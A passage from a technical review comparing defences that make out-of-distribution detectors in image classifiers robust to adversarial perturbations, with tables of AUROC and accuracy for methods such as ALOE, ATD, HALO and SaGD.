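EB-JDAT was more accurate and more robust than conventional adversarial training, but about six percentage points less accurate than a standard classifier on clean images. The paper's introduction gives 68.76% as its AutoAttack result, but its main comparison lists that number under projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT classified 68.4% of clean images correctly and 35.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.5% and 30.9% for the most robust conventional method. On 100 ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it reached 63.0% and 32.4%, compared with 61.9% and 24.5% for WEAT.

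Adding images from a separate generative model can also improve adversarial training. The strongest such method in the comparison used a million generated images. It reached 91.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 63.4% under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it would need about 1,438 hours on one graphics card, whereas EB-JDAT with SADAJEM took 67 hours.

### How much the density contributes

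Jiang and colleagues also trained the JEM++ version with some of the three terms switched off. The results suggest that learning the density of clean images contributed little to the robustness.

| Terms in training | Accuracy, unattacked | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of attacked images only | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| Labels and energy of attacked images | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| All three terms | 90.4% | 64.6% |

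Training only on the labels of attacked images, which the paper describes as standard adversarial training, gave 63.0%, well above the 55.5% of LAS-AWP. Most of EB-JDAT's lead must therefore come from something other than the energy terms, perhaps details of the training procedure. Adding the energy of attacked images raised the result by 1.7 points and prevented training from collapsing, as it otherwise did after 41 passes through the data. Adding the density of clean images slightly improved accuracy and the quality of generated images but not robustness.

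Gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give the attacker poor directions, can make measured robustness too high. Jiang and colleagues checked for several signs of it. Accuracy fell from 80.3% at a maximum norm of 4/255 to 2.3% at 32/255, as expected without gradient masking, and multi-step attacks were more effective than single-step attacks.

Two other results leave some doubt. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, left accuracy at 90.5%, so it found almost no successful perturbations, while the other three reduced accuracy to between 64% and 71%. In another test, attacks computed on a different network and transferred to EB-JDAT reduced its accuracy to 39.1%, although transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. TRADES also did much worse under transferred attacks, at 22.6%, so these attacks may have been larger than the direct ones, but the paper does not give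 their size. An independent test with attacks designed for EB-JDAT would resolve the doubt.

Jiang and colleagues did not test EB-JDAT on OOD inputs, attacked or unattacked. Its training should make it harder for an attacker to get a familiar image rejected. For example, if the threshold is −8 and an attack raises a familiar image's energy from −10 to −9, the detector still accepts it. But an attacker who wants an OOD image accepted has to lower its energy, say from −6 to −8, and no term in the objective specifically prevents this, because the search for attacks starts only from training images. *HALO* (2025) reports a similar gap in conventional adversarial training, which does not protect detection unless the training also includes attacked outliers.

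## Attack tests on out-of-distribution detectors

An attacker can make a detector fail in two ways. In a false acceptance, a small perturbation makes an OOD input look in-distribution, so the system acts on a meaningless prediction. In a false rejection, the perturbation makes an in-distribution input look OOD, so the system discards a good prediction. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that reads traffic signs. The car might accept a mailbox and classify it as a stop sign, or reject a real stop sign and drive on. Earlier work had mainly studied false acceptances, and GOOD and ProoD give guarantees only against those.

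### Why the class can hold while the verdict fails

A prediction is robust as long as the largest logit stays the largest. A detection score depends on more than which logit is largest, so an attacker can change whether the detector accepts an input without changing the predicted class. For example, if a three-class classifier accepts an input when its top probability is at least 0.9, an attacker can cause a rejection by lowering that probability below 0.9 while keeping it the highest of the three.

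| Input | Logits before | Top probability | Logits after | Top probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | accepted, then flagged |
| OOD | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | flagged, then accepted |

The network predicts the first class in all four cases. A test of robust accuracy would count the in-distribution input as a success and would exclude the OOD input.

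Researchers attack the in-distribution inputs, the OOD inputs or both, and attacks on both are much harder for a detector to withstand. If an in-distribution input scores 0.2, an OOD input scores 0.6 and an attack can move any score by 0.3, attacking only one of them leaves the pair in the right order. Attacking both gives 0.5 and 0.3, which reverses the order. AUROC under attack can therefore fall to zero. A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 under any attack, so a lower value is worse than having no detector.

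### ALOE

Chen and colleagues attacked several standard detectors and then proposed a defence called ALOE (Adversarial Learning with inlier and Outlier Exposure). ALOE combines adversarial training with outlier exposure, and it attacks the auxiliary outliers as well as the inliers. For each outlier, training searches for the perturbation that moves the class probabilities farthest from 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The network then learns to give every class equal probability on the perturbed outlier.

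The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets, with both in-distribution and OOD inputs attacked. Attack sizes are measured in the maximum norm. All methods except the Mahalanobis distance use the maximum softmax probability as the score.

| Method | Unattacked | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.885 | 0.325 | 0.011 |
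| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.015 |
| Adversarial training | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.480 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.755 |

Outlier exposure was the best of these detectors without an attack, but it did much worse than guessing when an attack changed each colour value by one level (1/255). ALOE kept most of its AUROC under the same attack, but the share of OOD images it accepted at the usual threshold (FPR95) rose from 5.5% to 54.0%. ALOE was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 (93.9% against 94.1%), and the gap was larger on CIFAR-100 (71.6% against 75.3%). On CIFAR-100, the 1/255 attack reduced ALOE's AUROC from 0.837 to 0.612.

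### The 2022 retest and ATD

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) objected in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that earlier tests used very small perturbations or attacked the wrong part of the system. They argued that a perturbation of 8/255 in maximum norm still leaves the content of a CIFAR-10 image unchanged, and repeated the tests at that size, attacking the detection score itself. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD sets. HAT (helper-based adversarial training) is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy, and OpenMax is a score that estimates the probability of an unknown class.

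| Method and score | Unattacked | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial training, maximum softmax | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

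Every earlier method fell below 0.5 when the attack covered both kinds of input. The vision transformer, the most accurate detector on unattacked images, ordered almost no pairs correctly.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed ATD, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator, in the same paper. A network trained with HAT computes robust features, and a small second network, the discriminator, classifies them as in-distribution or OOD. A third network generates artificial OOD features for training. The training procedure also uses photographs of food as real outliers. It attacks these and the in-distribution images, but not the generated features, because attacking those made the result worse. Replacing the robust features with those of an ordinary network lowered AUROC from 0.693 to 0.029 when both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked.

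ATD faced a stricter test than the other methods, since it was attacked with 100 steps and they were attacked with 10. However, its features came from a network trained on extra images, which the other defences did not have.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

An earlier defence, OSAD (Open-Set Adversarial Defense), had seemed robust in a test that attacked only its classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared an attack on the classifier with one on the detector, perturbing the in-distribution CIFAR-10 images in both cases.

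| Method | AUROC, classifier attacked | AUROC, detector attacked | Accuracy, classifier attacked | Accuracy, detector attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | 0.813 | 0.544 | 41.9% | 77.7% |
| ATD | 0.918 | 0.837 | 62.2% | 84.7% |

OSAD's AUROC was 0.827 without an attack. Attacking the classifier lowered it by only 0.014, while attacking the detector brought it close to chance. The small drop under the classifier attack doesn't show that the detector is robust, because that attack is designed to change the predicted class rather than the detection score. It may even shift the score in a way that makes detection easier.

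A detector's true worst-case AUROC may be lower than its AUROC under any attack tested, and the gap can be large when the attack was designed to change something other than the detection score. A high AUROC under attack therefore means little unless we know what the attack was designed to change.

### The right verdict on a perturbed normal input

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept an in-distribution image that someone has perturbed to fool the classifier. Chen and colleagues say it should. Under their definition, a permitted perturbation preserves the meaning of an input, so a perturbed in-distribution image stays in-distribution.

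Chen and colleagues supported this with a test in which the attack targeted only the classifier, at a size of 1/255. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, ALOE flagged 8.9% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images as OOD and an ordinary network flagged 10.8%. They concluded that such images are closer to in-distribution than to OOD. The test is weak evidence for that because it only measures how detectors respond, not how they should. The argument from meaning is stronger and doesn't depend on the test.

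ALOE's error rate in this test is 8.9% if the right verdict is to accept, and 91.1% if the right verdict is to flag.

Flagging attacked normal images as OOD makes sense when the classifier is not robust, because the attack usually produces a wrong class and rejecting the image prevents the error. If the classifier is robust, flagging throws away correct predictions and lets an attacker easily cause rejections. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, object that detectors that flag these images produce many unnecessary alarms. The choice between flagging and accepting attacked images should therefore depend on the classifier that the detector protects, and results obtained under the two conventions can't be compared.

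### Sixteen detectors under attacks on the classifier

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) mix the two conventions in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They adopt the definition by Chen and colleagues but score 16 post-hoc detectors by how well they flag perturbed normal images.

They also add to the definition a condition that the attack must change the classifier's attention map, which marks the parts of an image that influence the predicted class. Their own measurements make this condition doubtful, because DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class, succeeded on every image but left many attention maps almost unchanged.

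The next table shows five of the detectors on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. AUROC here measures how well each detector separates attacked normal images from unattacked ones, and the test contains no OOD images. The perturbations from the single-step attack and projected gradient descent have a maximum norm of 4/255. The patch attack changes one square of the image, with no limit on the size of the change.

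| Score | Projected gradient descent | Single step | DeepFool | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| Distance to nearby training features | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.900 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.510 |

Almost every image attacked with projected gradient descent looked more familiar than the unattacked images, as measured by the energy score. This is probably because the attack keeps raising the loss after the predicted class has changed, which makes the logit of a wrong class very large and the energy very low. DeepFool stops near the boundary between two classes, where the network is less confident, so the same scores detect its images somewhat better than guessing would.

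Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors are inadequate, and credit only the two Mahalanobis scores with partial success against three of the attacks. Even this overstates their success, because the ordinary Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance against the single-step attack, as did the relative version against the patch.

The value of 0.9995 shows that the distance is very good at detecting one attack that was not designed to evade it. Detection can be much worse when an attack targets the detector's score. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an attack aimed at the Mahalanobis score reduced its AUROC from 0.885 to 0.325 with a perturbation of only 1/255.

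Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. Level 1 uses strong attacks, without settings that weaken them. Level 2 moves from small networks on CIFAR-10 to larger ones and to datasets such as ImageNet. Level 3 requires a plan against attackers who work around the defence, and level 4 adds attacks adapted to the detector, including OOD inputs altered to look in-distribution. They would like every new detector to undergo at least level 1, and they don't regard level 4 as the ultimate goal of OOD detection. For false acceptances, though, the relevant testing begins at level 4, since a detector could pass the first two levels without being tested against an attack on its own score.

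### Four regions in a plane

A small experiment in *HALO* shows why robust classification does not produce robust detection. The training points fill four squares in a plane, each with sides of length 3. Two squares contain the two classes, and the other two contain outliers. An attacker may move a point by up to 1.5 in each coordinate. The areas that normal points and outliers can reach under these moves do not overlap, so a perfect classifier and detector exist.

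The first class lies in a square with horizontal coordinates from 0 to 3, and the nearest outliers lie in a square with horizontal coordinates from −7 to −4. If a vertical line separates accepted points from flagged ones, its position determines which attacks succeed.

| Points that must get the right verdict | Permitted positions of the line |
|---|---|
| Unattacked points only | between −4 and 0 |
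| Attacked normal points, unattacked outliers | between −4 and −1.5 |
| Unattacked normal points, attacked outliers | between −2.5 and 0 |
| Attacked points of both kinds | between −2.5 and −1.5 |

A line at −3.5 protects every normal point, but an outlier at −4 only has to move by more than 0.5 to be accepted. Training on attacked normal points does not push the line to the right.

The experiment compared four ways of training a small network, all with outlier exposure. Trained without attacks, the network separated normal points from outliers perfectly when the points were not attacked, but attacks could push some points across the boundaries. Training on attacked normal points made the network robust only to attacks on normal points, and training on attacked outliers made it robust only to attacks on outliers. Training on both made it robust in both classification and outlier detection.

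### The joint loss

HALO (Helper-based Adversarial OOD detection) applies the same idea to images. It extends the TRADES form of adversarial training. Write p(x) for the vector of class probabilities and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. For a normal training image x with label y, the loss is

−log p_y(x) + β max_δ KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) + γ × helper loss,

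and for an auxiliary outlier it is

η [KL(p(x), uniform) + β max_δ KL(p(x), p(x + δ))].

The first term in each line trains the network to output the true class for unattacked normal images and equal probabilities for unattacked outliers. The second term keeps that output stable under attack. For example, if an attack changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. With the default weight β = 3, this adds 0.68 to the loss of a normal image.

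Penalizing any change in the class probabilities is stricter than detection requires. HALO's score is a form of entropy, so it depends on how spread out the probabilities are, not on which class has the highest one. An attack that swapped the probabilities of two classes would incur a penalty without changing the entropy. The stricter penalty lets one term protect both the predicted class and the decision about whether the input is out-of-distribution.

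The helper loss comes from HAT, which moves an image twice as far as the attack did, to x + 2δ, and trains the network to give that point the label that an ordinary network assigns to x + δ. This discourages the network from keeping its output constant well beyond the intended attack size, which would lower accuracy with no benefit.

### What HALO gains and what it costs

The main test used CIFAR-10 as training data, attacks with a maximum norm of 8/255, and the six OOD sets of the *OpenOOD* benchmark. The table gives AUROC averaged over those six sets. ATOM is an earlier method that trains on attacked outliers but not on attacked normal images.

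| Method | Unattacked | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| TRADES | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

ATOM behaves like the toy network trained on attacked outliers alone. It has some protection against false acceptances and almost none against false rejections. TRADES was trained without outliers, which partly explains its low AUROC on unattacked images.

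HALO did best under all three attacks, but it scored lower than outlier exposure on unattacked images (0.911 against 0.966). In repeated runs, it correctly classified 84.2% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 47.6% under AutoAttack. An ordinary ResNet-18, the same type of network, classified 95.3% of unattacked images correctly in the study by Lorenz and colleagues. The training details differ, but a loss of about 11 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

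Most of the improvement in detection comes from the outlier terms. The *HALO* experiments compared versions with nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, HAT, which has no outlier terms, had an average AUROC of 0.437. HALO reached 0.588 without the helper loss and 0.604 with it. The helper loss also added almost one percentage point of accuracy.

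ATD's result depends strongly on the test. Its own paper reports 0.693 with both kinds of input attacked, but *HALO* reports 0.489 for ATD, using different OOD sets and features learned without extra images. When both methods used extra images, the averages were 0.608 for HALO and 0.591 for ATD. These averages are close because of MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits on which ATD reached 0.959. On the other five sets, the averages were 0.591 for HALO and 0.518 for ATD.

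### Checks on the attack, and harder data

Gradient masking could make HALO look more robust than it is. Increasing the attack from 40 to 120 steps left AUROC at 0.618 when both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked. Gradient-free attacks were weaker than gradient attacks, as expected without masking. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, AUROC was 0.686 under a gradient-free attack and 0.455 under the gradient attack. Attacks transferred from ATD were also weaker.

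When both kinds of input were attacked, HALO had an AUROC of 0.627 with the energy score, the same as with its usual score in that comparison. This result needs more caution because the attack changed only how evenly the probabilities were spread. Energy also depends on the average logit, which the attack did not target, so an attack on the energy itself might do more damage. The paper makes a similar reservation about the relative Mahalanobis distance.

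HALO's robustness on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to harder datasets. When it was trained on CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 0.776 without an attack and 0.303 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked. TRADES, which was trained without outliers, did slightly better under the same attack, at 0.324. HALO's accuracy on unattacked images was 60.5%, compared with 77.2% for the ordinary ResNet-18 of Lorenz and colleagues. When HALO was trained on TinyImageNet, its AUROC was also well below 0.5 with both kinds of image attacked, although the attack was only a quarter as large.

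The number of classes explains little of why HALO's AUROC is lower when it is trained on CIFAR-100 rather than CIFAR-10. With only the first 25 classes of CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, its AUROC under attack on both in-distribution and OOD images was 0.307, compared with 0.241 for all 100 classes. This is still far below its AUROC with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as training data.

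HALO did much better on German traffic signs with texture images as the OOD data. Its AUROC was 0.998 without an attack and 0.943 when both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked, compared with 0.810 for ATD and 0.004 for outlier exposure. This is an easy far-OOD task because textures look nothing like traffic signs. Detecting unfamiliar signs would be a harder test and more useful for a car.

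### Other defences from 2025

Three other methods from 2025 differ from HALO in the errors they address and in how their developers tested them.

SaGD (Sharpness-aware Geometric Defense), by Li, Chang and Chen, uses no outliers. It trains on attacked normal images and measures the distance from an input's features to nearby training features. Adversarial training tends to produce a sharp loss, where a small change in the weights can raise the loss a lot. SaGD therefore looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

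On CIFAR-10, SaGD had an average AUROC of 0.948 over unattacked images and five kinds of attack, compared with 0.874 for ATD. Its average FPR95 was 27.7%, compared with 42.6% for ATD. Removing the sharpness step lowered SaGD's average AUROC only to 0.945, while removing the adversarial training lowered it to 0.804. Using projected gradient descent as the training attack, instead of a noisier attack, reduced the AUROC on unattacked images to 0.603.

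These results probably overstate SaGD's robustness, because Li, Chang and Chen used standard attacks on classifiers and describe no attack on SaGD's distance score. On CIFAR-100, projected gradient descent slightly raised SaGD's AUROC, from 0.873 to 0.881, so it was not a serious test of the detector. The same attack reduced ATD's AUROC from 0.829 to 0.662, but that does not make the comparison fair to ATD, since an attack can work against one detector but not another.

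Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, attack only the outliers. They generate about 10,000 artificial images, move each one a single step in the direction that lowers its energy, and train the network to assign equal probability to every class on the resulting images. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. Detection on unattacked images also improved.

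However, the protection is narrower. Botschen and colleagues found that also perturbing the normal images in training significantly degraded performance, so they left that out, and they tested only attacks on OOD inputs. Under these single-step attacks, their networks did better than guessing, while ordinary outlier exposure did worse than guessing on some OOD sets when the perturbation was large. Multi-step attacks are usually stronger, so the networks' advantage over ordinary outlier exposure is uncertain against them.

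*Energy-Shaped Manifold Projections Enable Adversarial Detection* (2025) takes the other side in the dispute over perturbed normal images. It adds a second output to a classifier and trains this output to give low values to clean images and high values to attacked ones. On a version of CIFAR-10 with one class held out as OOD, the added output detected single-step and multi-step attacks even though the classifier itself was not robust. But it rejected few unrelated images, so learning to recognise attacks did not teach it to recognise unfamiliar images in general.

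| Method | Attacked examples in training | Inputs attacked in the test | Right verdict on an attacked normal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | normal images and outliers | both kinds, through the detection score | accept |
| SaGD | normal images | both kinds, through the classifier | accept |
| Adversarial outlier exposure | artificial outliers | OOD inputs, one step | not tested |
| Energy-shaped projection | normal images | normal images | flag |

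HALO has the most convincing evidence of the four because its main test attacked the score the detector used and covered both types of error. It also had the largest measured loss of accuracy. Adversarial outlier exposure is a less demanding method and may be enough where false rejections do little harm.

### Uncertainty estimates and regression networks

All of these attack tests used image classifiers. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish attacks that cause a wrong class from attacks on uncertainty estimates, citing 2023 work by Ledda and colleagues on the latter. An attacker could, for instance, raise or lower a network's uncertainty estimate without changing its prediction.

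Such an attack could target a detector based on evidence, such as the Natural Posterior Network. The network computes evidence from the density of the features, which has a gradient with respect to the input, so an attacker can try to follow that gradient to raise or lower the evidence. In the earlier regression example, the network predicted a mean of 5 and the prior mean was 0. If an attack on an unfamiliar input raised the evidence from 0.01 to 99, the output would change from a very wide distribution around 0.05 to a narrow one around 4.95, and the system would rely on a prediction it should have ignored.

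The opposite attack, which lowers the evidence on a familiar input, is worse for regression than for classification. In regression, it would move the predicted number almost to the prior mean, even if it did not affect the network's own estimate before that estimate is combined with the prior. In classification with equal prior probabilities, it would lower the confidence but not change the most likely class. Density-Regression and DAB avoid this problem because their scores do not change the predicted number.

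These consequences follow from the formulas, which do not show how small a perturbation would be enough. The tests of ALOE, ATD and HALO cannot establish this either, because those detectors use class probabilities or a separate discriminator.

Neither of the two nearest results shows whether a regression network can still recognise OOD inputs under attack. The signed distance detector of Béthune and colleagues could check the inputs of a regression network, but their attack results are for images. The attacks on LipSSD's predicted boxes did not test OOD detection.

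A proper test on tables of measurements would also need a new way to limit the perturbation. On images, a limit of 8/255 means the same for every pixel. In a table about buildings, that same change, about 0.03, might be trivial for floor area in square metres and large for the share of the walls that is glass. The researcher would have to set a limit for each column, based on measurement error or what an attacker could plausibly alter.
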